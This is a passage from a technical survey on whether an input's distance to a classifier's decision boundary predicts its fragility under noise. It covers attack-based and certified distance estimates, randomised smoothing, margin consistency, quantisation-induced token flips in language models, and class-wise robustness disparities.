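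uᵀΣu = 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.442

The standard deviation towards the boundary is √0.442 = 0.665 mm, so the seed flips with probability Φ(−0.7/0.665), or 14.6%.

Suppose instead that one camera measurement tends to be too high when the other is too low, with a correlation of −0.8 between their errors. The last term changes sign, so the variance falls to 0.058 and the standard deviation to 0.241 mm. The flip probability is Φ(−0.7/0.241), or 0.18%. The seed, the boundary and the size of the error in each measurement are unchanged. On a graph, the errors form an ellipse of the same shape in both cases, but it is turned by 90 degrees, which changes the flip probability by a factor of 80.

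A single flat boundary still keeps the ranking by distance intact, unless the noise itself varies from input to input.

Distance can account for the direction of the noise if the features are first rescaled so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, as engineers do before they look for the nearest failure point. The distance to the boundary is then d/√(uᵀΣu), which is 1.05 for the seed under one camera and 2.91 under the other. However, distance cannot distinguish a corner from a circle under any rescaling.

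### Why the nearest counterfactual is not enough

*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) combines these ideas in one argument. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different label. People use counterfactuals to explain decisions, such as by telling a loan applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. The nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, so its distance from the input is the boundary distance. In 2020, Sharma and colleagues proposed this distance as a general robustness score for single predictions.

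Scher and Trügler argue that the score cannot show how robust a prediction is to unintended disturbances, such as measurement errors and mistakes in data processing. In one of their examples, an insurer rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different input values would not have changed the decision. The insurer needs to know how likely the label is to change under realistic errors. Their measure, "real-world-robustness", is one minus the flip probability, and each input can have its own noise distribution. For example, a temperature sensor may be less accurate in hot weather, and a percentage cannot go above 100.

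Their central observation is that a given flip probability can arise in different ways. The other label may cover a small region that the noise often reaches, or a large region in which each point is improbable. They draw two equally robust inputs to illustrate this. One is close to the boundary, and so has the nearer counterfactual, but only a narrow range of directions leads across. The other is much farther away, but many directions lead across the boundary.

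The shapes used earlier can put numbers on the drawing. With two features and noise of 0.5, the flip probability is 2.3% for a corner at distance 0.73, a flat boundary at distance 1 and a circle of radius 1.375. A score based on distance would rate the input in the circle almost twice as robust as the one facing the corner.

They also present the converse case, in which two inputs have equally distant counterfactuals but the boundary's shape makes one less robust. An appendix gives an exact solution for a two-step decision tree that assigns one label only if both features exceed their thresholds, which makes the boundary a right angle. Far from the corner, distance and flip probability carry similar information. Near the corner they diverge, because an input inside the angle can cross either edge, while distance measures only how far away the nearer one is. With noise of 0.5, an input inside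 the angle and 1 away from both edges flips in 4.5% of draws. An input outside the angle, 1 away from the tip along the diagonal, flips about a seventh as often, in 0.6% of draws.

A third drawing shows inputs at the same distance from similar stretches of boundary, but with elliptical noise oriented in different directions. Scher and Trügler say that using the probability density of the noise at the nearest counterfactual would correct the score here. It fails for the other two drawings because the density at one point doesn't measure how much of the other label's region lies around it. For the same reason, they argue, a different distance function would help with noise that is stronger in some directions but not with a boundary whose distance varies by direction.

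They concede that the objection about shape disappears for linear classifiers. The objection about noise remains, because two inputs beside the same straight boundary can still have errors oriented in different directions. The seed example shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

The argument proves that inputs at equal distance from the boundary need not be equally robust. Scher and Trügler also say that the problem affects every classifier with a curved boundary, which is too strong. Suppose one label covers the inside of a sphere and the other covers everything outside. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the flip probability of an input inside the sphere depends only on its distance from the centre, and so only on its distance from the boundary. Distance then ranks those inputs perfectly, although the boundary is curved everywhere. Distance can rank inputs wrongly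 when the boundary has different shapes around them, or when the noise differs between them. The drawings show that this can happen, but not how often it does in a trained classifier.

### How much the counterexamples matter in practice

The calculations above, including those for corners and spheres, may have little relevance to trained networks. If these networks have nearly flat boundaries around their inputs, and the noise is equally strong in all directions, the flip probability will be close to Φ(−d/s), and distance will rank inputs almost correctly.

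Fawzi and colleagues tested semi-random noise and got results close to the flat-boundary prediction. They also estimated the boundary's curvature from two-dimensional slices, and found it small enough to meet their theorem's condition when the attacker controls only a thousandth as many directions as the image has dimensions. The tight sphere is easier to rule out. If every image sat in one, random noise slightly larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation would flip every label, but image classifiers tolerate far more noise than that.

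Han and colleagues also offer some support for treating the boundaries as flat nearby. They estimate flip probabilities by replacing each boundary with a flat one, and prove for a family of curved boundaries that the possible error grows with the curvature and the amount of noise. In a network trained on small colour photographs, the estimates were accurate for small noise and worsened as the noise increased. However, their method combines the boundaries of all the rival labels, not just the nearest one.

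"Nearly flat" is a strict condition. For example, suppose an image has 3,072 features, the noise in each feature is half as large as the distance to the boundary, and the boundary curves around the image equally in every direction. Even if the radius of the curve is 3,800 times the distance, the noise moves the image far enough sideways to bring the boundary a tenth closer. A boundary with this radius would look almost perfectly straight in a slice, unless the slice extended very far sideways.

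If the boundary bends by about the same amount near every input, however, the ranking would barely change. All flip probabilities would be higher, or all lower, than the formula predicts, but more distant inputs would still be safer. Distance would fail to predict which inputs are fragile only if the net bending varied between inputs by enough to matter relative to the differences in distance. A shift of a tenth would matter little in a dataset where distances vary twofold, but among inputs chosen to have matching distances, it could account for most of the remaining differences in flip rate.

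The assumption about noise is harder to defend than the assumption that the boundary is flat. Independent noise of equal strength in every feature is easy to analyse and generate, but an unsteady camera or a drifting sensor can produce errors that rise and fall together across many features. The direction of these errors affects how often they flip the prediction, even when the boundary is perfectly flat, so anyone who compares inputs by distance has to measure the noise as well as the boundary.

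## How boundary distance is estimated in neural networks

The seed machine's boundary is a straight line, so one division gives the distance to it. No such formula exists for deep networks in general, so their reported distances are bounds or estimates. An attack that switches the label gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change below a certain size can switch it gives a lower bound. The score gap is a rough substitute that takes almost no computation. Nayak and colleagues' claim about images at similar distances can be no more accurate than the distances it relies on, and the same is true of studies that compare groups of inputs.

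### Why the exact distance is out of reach

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's score for each label is a linear function of the input, and the boundary between two labels is flat. But moving the input can switch some units, and each combination of states has its own linear scores. A network with 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. It is easy to find a point on the boundary, but proving that it is the nearest one requires ruling out closer points in every combination that occurs at a smaller distance from the input.

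Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, say the exact distance is intractable to compute for deep networks. They report that exact verification methods can handle at most about 100,000 activations (unit outputs) in practice, and that even approximate methods struggle with large image classifiers and transformers.

One can still search for the nearest boundary point, without a guarantee of finding it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, minimised the distance from an image to a second point where two labels tie and no other label scores higher. This problem can have many local solutions, which are nearer to the image than the boundary points around them but not necessarily the nearest overall. On a 12-layer network that told ships from planes, several optimisation programs almost always reached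 the same point, but for fewer than 5% of images one type of algorithm found a closer one. The agreement is encouraging, though all the programs could have missed the same nearer point. The network was also small and used only 200 numbers per image.

Some classifiers are designed so that the boundary distance doesn't have to be estimated. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few typical examples of each label, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the closest one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that the boundary distance has an exact formula because the classifier's decisions depend only on distances to a finite set of prototypes.

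### Upper bounds from attacks

If a perturbation switches the label, the boundary is no farther away than the length of that perturbation, though a shorter one might also switch it. A failed attack gives no upper bound, and a better attack might have succeeded.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed *DeepFool* (2015), the attack that repeatedly treats the scores as linear, to find short perturbations. Write g(x) for the score of the current label minus the score of a rival. If g is linear with weight vector w, the shortest change that makes the scores tie is

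δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖²

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that for a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient, the vector of slopes of g at the current input. DeepFool recalculates the gradient after each step. If there are several rival labels, it steps towards the boundary that is closest under the linear approximation.

A one-feature example shows why DeepFool repeats its step. If g(x) = x² − 1 and the input is x = 3, the nearest tie is at x = 1, so the true distance is 2. At x = 3 the gap is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first step has length 8/6 = 1.33 and stops well short. Recalculating from each new point brings the total to 1.87, then 1.99, and it soon settles at 2. With many features, the steps can also change direction, so the final point may not be the nearest. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly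 classes DeepFool as a heuristic that is effective in practice but not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool is one of several minimum-norm attacks, which try to find the shortest successful perturbation, whereas PGD searches within a fixed radius. Many minimum-norm attacks cross the boundary, move back towards the original input while staying close to the boundary, and keep the shortest perturbation that worked. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks, notes that researchers usually compare minimum-norm attacks by mean or median perturbation length. That shows which attack came closer to the boundary on average, but not how far either was from the best possible result.

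Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give an example of how large the error can be. For one image, a common type of attack with a limit of 0.5 found a perturbation of length 0.494, while their own search found the boundary at 0.178. Part of this error was avoidable, because the straight line from the original image to the perturbed one had already crossed the boundary much closer to the original. An image whose true distance was 0.494 would have looked equally far away, though it was nearly three times as far. Two equally distant images can also look different if the attack finds a close boundary point for one and only a farther point for the other, which then looks safer. With its limit of 0.5, the attack would have found nothing for another image, which lay 2.14 from the nearest boundary point they could find.

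Stopping after DeepFool's first step takes less computation but gives a less accurate estimate. This first-order estimate divides the score gap by the length of the gradient. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, it was generally too small, by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Because the error grows with distance, the estimates can make images seem more similar in distance than they are. For example, images at distances of 0.01 and 0.2 could be estimated at 0.005 and 0.01, which would reduce a twentyfold difference to a twofold one.

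Most of the error came from the estimated length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient's direction all the way to the boundary, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the shortest they had found. But for 7% of the images, this path left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary.

### Lower bounds from proofs

A lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires a proof that no perturbation shorter than the bound reaches it. One approach bounds how fast the score gap can change as the input moves. If moving the input by one unit changes the gap by at most L, the gap's Lipschitz constant, then an input with score gap g must move at least g/L to reach the boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this bound for L2 distance.

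For the seed machine, L is the length of the weight vector, so the bound equals the exact distance. The bound is much weaker for a curved function, because L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere. In the one-feature example, if x can be as large as 10, the slope can reach 20. The guaranteed distance is then 8/20 = 0.4, a fifth of the true one. Computing L exactly is hard for a deep network. Sampling slopes at many points gives an estimate of L, but the sample may miss the steepest point, so the resulting distance is no longer guaranteed.

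Formal verification checks whether any change to the input within a given radius can switch the label. Exact methods translate the network into constraints and search for such a change. Given enough time, they either find one or prove that none exists. Faster methods replace the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains them. If the label is the same throughout this set, no change within the radius can switch it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because the set may include outputs that the network can't produce. The largest radius a method can verify is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

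Upper and lower bounds on distance can show which of two images is farther from the decision boundary. If one image's distance lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and another's between 0.6 and 0.9, the second is farther away. If the ranges overlap, either image could be nearer, even when an attack found perturbations of equal length for both.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains lower bounds for large networks by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s per feature to the input, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The whole procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of its top label under the noise. If p is above one half, no change to the input with an L2 length below

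s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can switch the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.977, the guaranteed radius is about 1.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, so some copies leave the region where the original network gives the top label. Among all regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses copies fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. In that case, the input starts at a distance of s · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the top label's share falls to one half when the input reaches it. For a region of any other shape, the share falls no faster, so the top label keeps its majority over at least that distance.

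In practice, p is estimated by sampling, which limits the radius that can be proved. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46 times s. With 100,000 copies, the largest provable radius at that confidence is 3.81 times s.

This radius guarantees only the smoothed classifier's label, not the original network's. Suppose a thin spike of another label's region ends 0.01 from an input, and 99% of noisy copies keep their label when s is 0.5. The smoothed classifier has a guaranteed radius of 1.16, but a change of 0.01 toward the spike still switches the original network's label. The two classifiers can also disagree about the unperturbed input. At the centre of the 100-dimensional sphere described earlier, with radius 1 and s = 0.2, almost every noisy copy lands outside, so the smoothed classifier returns the outside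 label.

If the top label is the original network's label, the exact value of p is one minus that network's flip probability under the same noise. Ranking inputs by smoothing radius is therefore the same as ranking them by flip probability, apart from sampling error. A study that used this radius as its distance to test whether distance predicts flips under the same noise would be comparing a quantity with itself.

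### Margin consistency

The score gap can be computed without search, proof or sampling. Its size has no fixed relation to boundary distance, but it could still rank inputs correctly by that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller boundary distance also has the smaller score gap. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for detecting fragile inputs from the score gap. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every radius some cutoff on the gap separates the inputs closer to the boundary than that radius from the rest. If the gap ranks two inputs in the wrong order, no cutoff classifies both correctly at a radius between their boundary distances.

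Their argument for why this might hold starts with the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of them. In the space of features, the boundary between labels i and j is therefore flat, and its distance is

(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where f is a score and w is a label's weight vector. The norm in the denominator depends on which norm measures the distance. If the denominator is the same for every pair of labels, which they call the equidistance assumption, the distance to the nearest of these boundaries is just the score gap divided by a constant. They also calculated the exact feature-space distance for most of their networks, and it did little better than the score gap.

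No theorem covers the step from distances in feature space back to distances in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the earlier layers preserve distances, up to a scaling factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because it only puts an upper limit on the gap. With L = 1, inputs at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary could have gaps of 0.9 and 0.3, so the farther input would have the smaller gap.

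The study tested 32 networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels. All had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs chosen to raise its loss. The L-infinity distances came from FAB, a minimum-norm attack, so they were upper bounds. As a check, the share of images that were correctly labelled and farther than 8/255 from the boundary was compared with the result from a standard attack suite. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. This supports the estimated share at that radius, but not the distance estimated for each image.

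Kendall's rank correlation, the measure of agreement, is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks and from 0.74 to 0.85 for CIFAR-100. A correlation of 0.75 means that the score gap correctly orders about seven in eight pairs of images. Results were similar for ten networks trained for L2 robustness (0.66 to 0.80) and five trained on ImageNet (0.63 to 0.78).

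With correlations this high, the gap can be used to detect fragile images. Ngnawé and colleagues set a cutoff on the gap to catch 95% of the images that FAB could switch within 8/255. In the 30 networks with strong correlations, that cutoff also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images. They could closely estimate a network's robust accuracy on the full test set by attacking only 500 images to choose a cutoff.

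The other two CIFAR-10 networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. The first was trained with MMA and the second with a 2023 method based on how the boundary moves during training. Both methods try to increase boundary distance directly, but that may be a coincidence, since an L2 network trained with MMA reached 0.66. Low robustness doesn't explain the low correlations, because the second network was among the most robust tested.

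To address this, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict boundary distance from the features, using 5,000 images whose distances they had estimated by attack. This raised the correlations for both networks, but not to the level of the other 30.

| Network | Correlation: score gap | Correlation: learned score | Robust images flagged: score gap | Robust images flagged: learned score |
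|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | 0.28 | 0.57 | 83% | 51% |
| 2023 boundary method | 0.43 | 0.62 | 83% | 33% |

The results don't extend to networks without adversarial training, where nearly every image is fragile at the usual radius. They also don't show that the gap can separate images at nearly equal distances, which are the easiest to misorder. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect ranking by distance would miss differences in how much unsafe space surrounds inputs at the same distance.

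Using score gaps to compare classes requires particular care. In a strongly consistent network, differences between classes in boundary distance also appeared in the score gaps, but in a weakly consistent one the correlation between distance and gap varied widely from class to class. Definitions of the gap also differ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines it as the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so it is negative for misclassified inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues use the predicted label's score in place of the correct label's.

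*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies margin consistency to classifying lung tumours from tissue images. It repeats the caution that boundary distance is hard to interpret in brittle networks that have not been adversarially trained.

### Score gaps and rounding errors in language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) much as a classifier chooses a label. It scores every candidate and, in the simplest setting, picks the one with the highest score. To save memory and time, engineers run these models with less precise numbers, which is called quantisation when the numbers are stored in very few bits. The resulting errors shift the scores slightly. Several papers from 2026 tested whether the chosen token changes more often when the top two scores are close.

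Here the noise is in the computation, and the gap is a difference in scores. Success in this setting is therefore no evidence that an input's distance to the boundary predicts the effect of input noise. This test is also easier, because the errors and the gap are in the same units. With input noise, a small amount of noise can close a large gap if the scores change steeply around the input.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those 59, the two best tokens had exactly tied scores in BF16 where the outputs first differed. When the outputs agreed, the gap between the two best scores was typically several points, although the rounding error accumulated inside the model was about the same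 as when they differed.

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) changed only the program that multiplied 8-bit numbers, then compared the tokens the two versions chose at 16,384 positions. Both versions received the same preceding text, so an early switch could not cause later ones. The token switched at 4.7% of positions overall. The rate was 34% in the tenth of positions with the smallest gaps and zero above a gap of about 9.

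*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that a system can pick or learn from the better ones. They stored the models' weights in 4 bits and counted how often the preferred answer in a pair changed. For two answers whose scores differ by m, they predicted that the preference would change with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the change in the score gap. This is the flat-boundary formula with the score gap in place of distance.

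Switches were concentrated at small gaps, with at least 89% below 2σ in every setting. The formula was less reliable for the number of switches. In all 30 settings where the model gave each answer a single score, the formula predicted too many switches, typically by 20% to 45%. For language models that compared two answers directly, it predicted too few in two of six settings. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would switch, but 37.6% did.

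The Gaussian curve fitted better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which covers language models that fill in several tokens at once. The curve differed from the observed switch rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. This was an easier test, because the researchers fitted the curve's scale to the switches, while Shewale and colleagues measured σ from the changes in the scores.

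Token gaps help predict whether a whole answer will change, but answer length may explain part of the relationship. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), which compares software settings for running language models, an answer that changed had smaller token gaps than one that didn't in 89% of comparisons. Answer length predicted changes almost as well, at 88%, since a longer answer has more places where two tokens can nearly tie. With a coarser 8-bit format, the figure for gaps fell to 78% because that format also changed answers with moderate gaps.

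## Studies of groups: are classes nearer the boundary more fragile?

Averaging over hundreds of images partly cancels the errors in their estimated distances, so comparing groups is a natural way to test whether distance predicts vulnerability. The groups may be classes, such as cats and cars, or photographs of people of different ages and races. The studies agree that some groups lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. They provide less evidence that distance explains fragility, because most of them define fragility by distance.

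### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, say that a classifier has a robustness bias if one group's inputs lie significantly closer to the boundary, or significantly farther from it, than the rest. For a group P and a distance τ, they calculate

I(τ) = (correctly labelled inputs in P farther than τ from the boundary) / (all inputs in P)

This measure is the share of the group that stays correct when an attacker can change an input by at most τ. The paper's example compares two classifiers that both label every point correctly, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. At the same τ, the first leaves 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another open to attack, while the second leaves 30% of each.

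Nanda and colleagues summarize each group with one number, the area under its curve of I(τ) against τ, and compare these areas across groups. The area is the group's average distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Groups with equal areas can still differ at a particular τ. Suppose every input in one group lies at distance 2, while the other group is split evenly between distances 1 and 3. The areas are equal, but changes of length 1.5 can change the predicted class for half of the second group and none of the first.

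Accuracy also affects the area. If a classifier labels 80% of one group correctly and 60% of another, the second group's area is a quarter smaller even when the correctly labelled inputs in both groups are equally far from the boundary. This could matter a good deal here, because the networks were right only about 70% of the time on one set of faces and 50% on the other.

The study tested five image networks that were standard at the time, including VGG19 and ResNet50, none of them adversarially trained. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of face photographs, UTKFace and Adience. The networks predicted age groups from the faces, a task that Nanda and colleagues call flawed and use only as a demonstration. Dividing the data by class, gender and race gave 151 groups.

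On UTKFace, every network's predictions were less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled black than for the rest. Predictions were more robust for children up to 15 and people labelled Asian. In one example, an L2 change of 0.5 switched the predicted age group of a black woman but not of a white man. Some other age groups were robust in one network and fragile in another, so Nanda and colleagues conclude that the data and the network both contribute to the gaps. They show the sizes of the gaps mainly in heat maps and curves, and the numbers they report are mostly for how often different methods agree on a gap's direction.

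Those figures come from a comparison with logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the distance to the boundary can be calculated exactly. The comparison used two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which also searches for short perturbations. Each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of the 151 cases. DeepFool finds the exact distance to a flat boundary in one step, so if all the calculations used the same linear classifier, it should have matched in almost every case. On the five networks, the two attacks gave the same answer in 708 of 755 comparisons, although two attacks can make the same mistakes.

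Randomised smoothing agreed with the exact calculation less often, in 101 of 151 cases. Nanda and colleagues treat the smoothing radius as a lower bound on distance, but comparing this radius between groups is closer to comparing how likely noise is to flip their predictions. Smoothing and DeepFool agreed on the direction of the gap between groups in 83% of comparisons on Adience, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on UTKFace, but only 54% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give about 50%.

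On three of the datasets, groups nearer the boundary also tended to tolerate less random noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so many of its gaps may be too small for their direction to be reliable. Nanda and colleagues advise against relying much on this comparison, because smoothing measures an altered version of the classifier.

### Boundary error for cats and cars

Xu and colleagues compared classes at one fixed radius instead. They trained PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training. They then attacked both versions with PGD, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. The normally trained network had a robust error (the share of images misclassified under attack) of 100% for every class. After adversarial training, the robust error was 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars.

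Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training causes the large differences between classes. But a robust error of 100% in every class of a normally trained network only means that every correctly classified image lay within 8/255 of the boundary. Some classes could still have been several times as far from the boundary as others. Nanda and colleagues found differences between classes in normally trained networks because they measured distances instead of testing a single radius.

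Robust error is standard error, measured without perturbation, plus boundary error, which the attack adds. The standard and robust errors below are from Xu and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Class | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Correctly labelled images that PGD switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 73% |
| Deer | 20.8% | 53.9% | 74.7% | 68% |
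| Dog | 26.9% | 39.5% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Ship | 6.4% | 34.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
| Car | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% | 30% |

The robust errors of cats and cars differ by 48.4 percentage points. Standard error accounts for 28.7 of these points and boundary error for 19.7, so more than half of the gap comes from images that the network mislabelled even without an attack. Deer have a higher boundary error than cats.

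However, boundary error understates how close the cats are to the boundary, because it is a share of all cat images and the network labelled only 65% of those correctly. Of the correctly labelled images, PGD switched 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars, so the cats do lie closer to the boundary than the cars.

The fragile classes are also hard to recognise. The ten classes fall in almost the same order when ranked by the normally trained network's standard error as when ranked by the adversarially trained network's robust error, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Cats' resemblance to dogs, for example, could both make them hard to recognise and place them near the boundary. With only ten classes, it is hard to separate the effect of distance from that of general difficulty.

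The pattern also held in a wider network, where the robust errors were 77.2% for cats and 29.3% for cars. When Xu and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, cats and dogs again had high errors, while cars and ships had low ones. This is some evidence that the ranking of classes carries over to random noise.

### Why adversarial training could widen the gap

Xu and colleagues explain the disparity with a model of two equally common classes, which are round Gaussian clouds with different spreads. The classifier separates them with a straight boundary. Normal training places the boundary where it misclassifies the fewest points, while adversarial training minimizes the number misclassified after the worst permitted perturbation.

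That perturbation moves every point towards the other class by the same amount, so adversarial training in this model is the same as normal training with the two centres closer together. The best boundary lies where the two classes are equally dense, and it shifts towards the more spread-out class as the centres get closer.

In their illustration, the centres are at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), the variances are 1 and 2, and a perturbation can change each feature by 0.5. With these settings, the best straight boundaries give the following results.

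| | Compact class, normal training | Compact class, adversarial training | Spread-out class, normal training | Spread-out class, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Robust error | 4.3% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| L2 distance from centre to boundary | 2.43 | 2.58 | 3.23 | 3.08 |

Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training lowers the compact class's standard error and raises the spread-out class's. It also reverses which class has the higher robust error. Even after the boundary has moved, though, the centre of the spread-out class remains farther from it than the centre of the compact class. The spread-out class is more fragile because its members are more scattered, so more of them lie close to the boundary. Which class is nearer the boundary therefore depends on whether one compares average distances or the share of inputs within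 a given radius of it.

In real networks, adversarial training usually raises every class's error on unperturbed inputs. To reproduce this, Xu and colleagues add many weak features that a small perturbation can overwhelm. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the spread-out class loses more.

In the model, a difference in spread is enough to produce a disparity, but this doesn't establish that cats are more spread out than cars. Resemblance between classes is another possible cause. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cats are close in meaning to dogs, birds and deer and far from automobiles and trucks, and suggests that classes therefore influence the boundary's position unequally.

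Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, removed the four hardest CIFAR-10 classes (bird, cat, deer and dog) and retrained the network. The worst class's robust error fell from 81.2% to 49.3%, though much of that fall is automatic because the hardest classes no longer counted. When they removed four easy classes instead, the worst class's robust error barely changed, at 80.5%. This fits the idea that the hard classes are fragile because they resemble each other.

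### Moving the boundary away from weak classes

If nearness makes a class fragile, moving the boundary away from it should make it less fragile. Nanda and colleagues tried this by training with a penalty for unequal distances, and the gaps shrank. They used the first-order estimate of distance, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found could be far too small.

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning, limits how far any class's standard or boundary error may exceed the average. When a class goes over the limit, the "Reweight" version gives its errors more weight in training, while the "Remargin" version trains the class against larger perturbations, up to 16/255. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 5 percentage points.

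| Training | Worst standard error | Worst boundary error | Worst robust error | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 33.8% | 55.9% | 82.7% | 56.4% |
| Reweight | 22.5% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| Remargin | 24.9% | 50.6% | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| Both | 26.8% | 44.5% | 69.5% | 52.7% |

Reweighting lowered the worst robust error by 9.4 points but hardly changed the worst boundary error. The improvement came mostly from fewer ordinary mistakes, so robust error can fall substantially even when few images move out of the attack's range. Combining both versions lowered the worst boundary error by 11.4 points but raised the average standard error from 15.5% to 17.0%.

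A test on the deer class suggests why reweighting did so little for boundary error. As Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the class's boundary error, it fell, but the standard error rose. Training with larger perturbations lowered the class's boundary error without raising its standard error.

Sun and colleagues got a smaller benefit when they ran the combined method themselves. The worst robust error fell from 81.2% to only 80.6% with the 5-point limit, and to 76.2% with a 7-point limit. Their own method lowered it to 70.3%. Each group tested its own proposal, so the size of the benefit from Fair Robust Learning is uncertain.

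Their method tries to equalise the number of attack steps that each class needs, because they take this number to reflect distance from the boundary. They report that classes needing more steps on average also have higher robust accuracy. But they let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps within 8/255. If an image that never switches counts as 1,000 steps, the average depends mostly on the share of such images, which is the robust accuracy. A class in which 60% of images never switch would then average at least 600 steps, however close the other 40% were to the boundary.

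Later methods also treat each class differently. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several, including DAFA, which gives each class its own perturbation size and loss weight and trades robustness between similar classes.

### Equal distance as the definition of fairness

Later work on robustness bias defines a dataset as unbiased if the regions occupied by its classes are all equally far from the decision boundary, and counts a network trained on such data as unbiased too, because all the classes must then be equally robust to noise. Yet the same work cites the finding by Nayak and colleagues that inputs at the same distance can differ in vulnerability, which directly challenges that reasoning.

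Even for worst-case noise, two classes can be equally far from the boundary but differ in robustness if each class's distance is measured from its nearest input. Suppose all the inputs in one class are at distance 1, while another class has 1% at distance 1 and the rest at distance 5. Both classes are then at distance 1, but a perturbation of length 2 could push every input in the first class across the boundary and only 1% of the inputs in the second.

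The experiments calculate a bias score from classification results and don't measure these distances. For each class, they divide the number of inputs misclassified under noise by the number classified correctly, then subtract the average of this ratio over the other classes. The bias score is the largest such difference in absolute value. Because the score uses ratios instead of error rates, the same gap in error rates gives a much higher score when errors are common. Two classes with error rates of 10% and 15% get a score of about 0.07, while error rates of 90% and 95% give a score of 10.

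The main example is a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. Its training data covered 38 patients, 27 with one type and 11 with the other. Under noise, the network made more mistakes on the rarer type. Deleting patients at random until the two types were equally common did not remove the difference, so unequal numbers were not the whole cause.

The proposed remedy adds artificial patients and removes near-duplicates, guided by the noise that the network tolerates. It lowered the average bias score from 0.22 to 0.12. On a dataset of three iris species with equal numbers of each, the score rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. The leukaemia test set had only 14 patients of the rarer type. At a single noise level, going from two errors to three among them would change that type's ratio by 0.11, about as much as the whole improvement.

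The noise also makes these results hard to relate to distance. It ranged from 1% to 40% of each measurement's value, so patients with high gene activity received larger perturbations than those with low activity, and two patients at the same distance from the boundary could receive different amounts of noise. Because the bias score counts errors rather than distances, it could have helped test whether equally distant classes are equally robust, but this would also have required measuring the distances.

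### What class averages leave open

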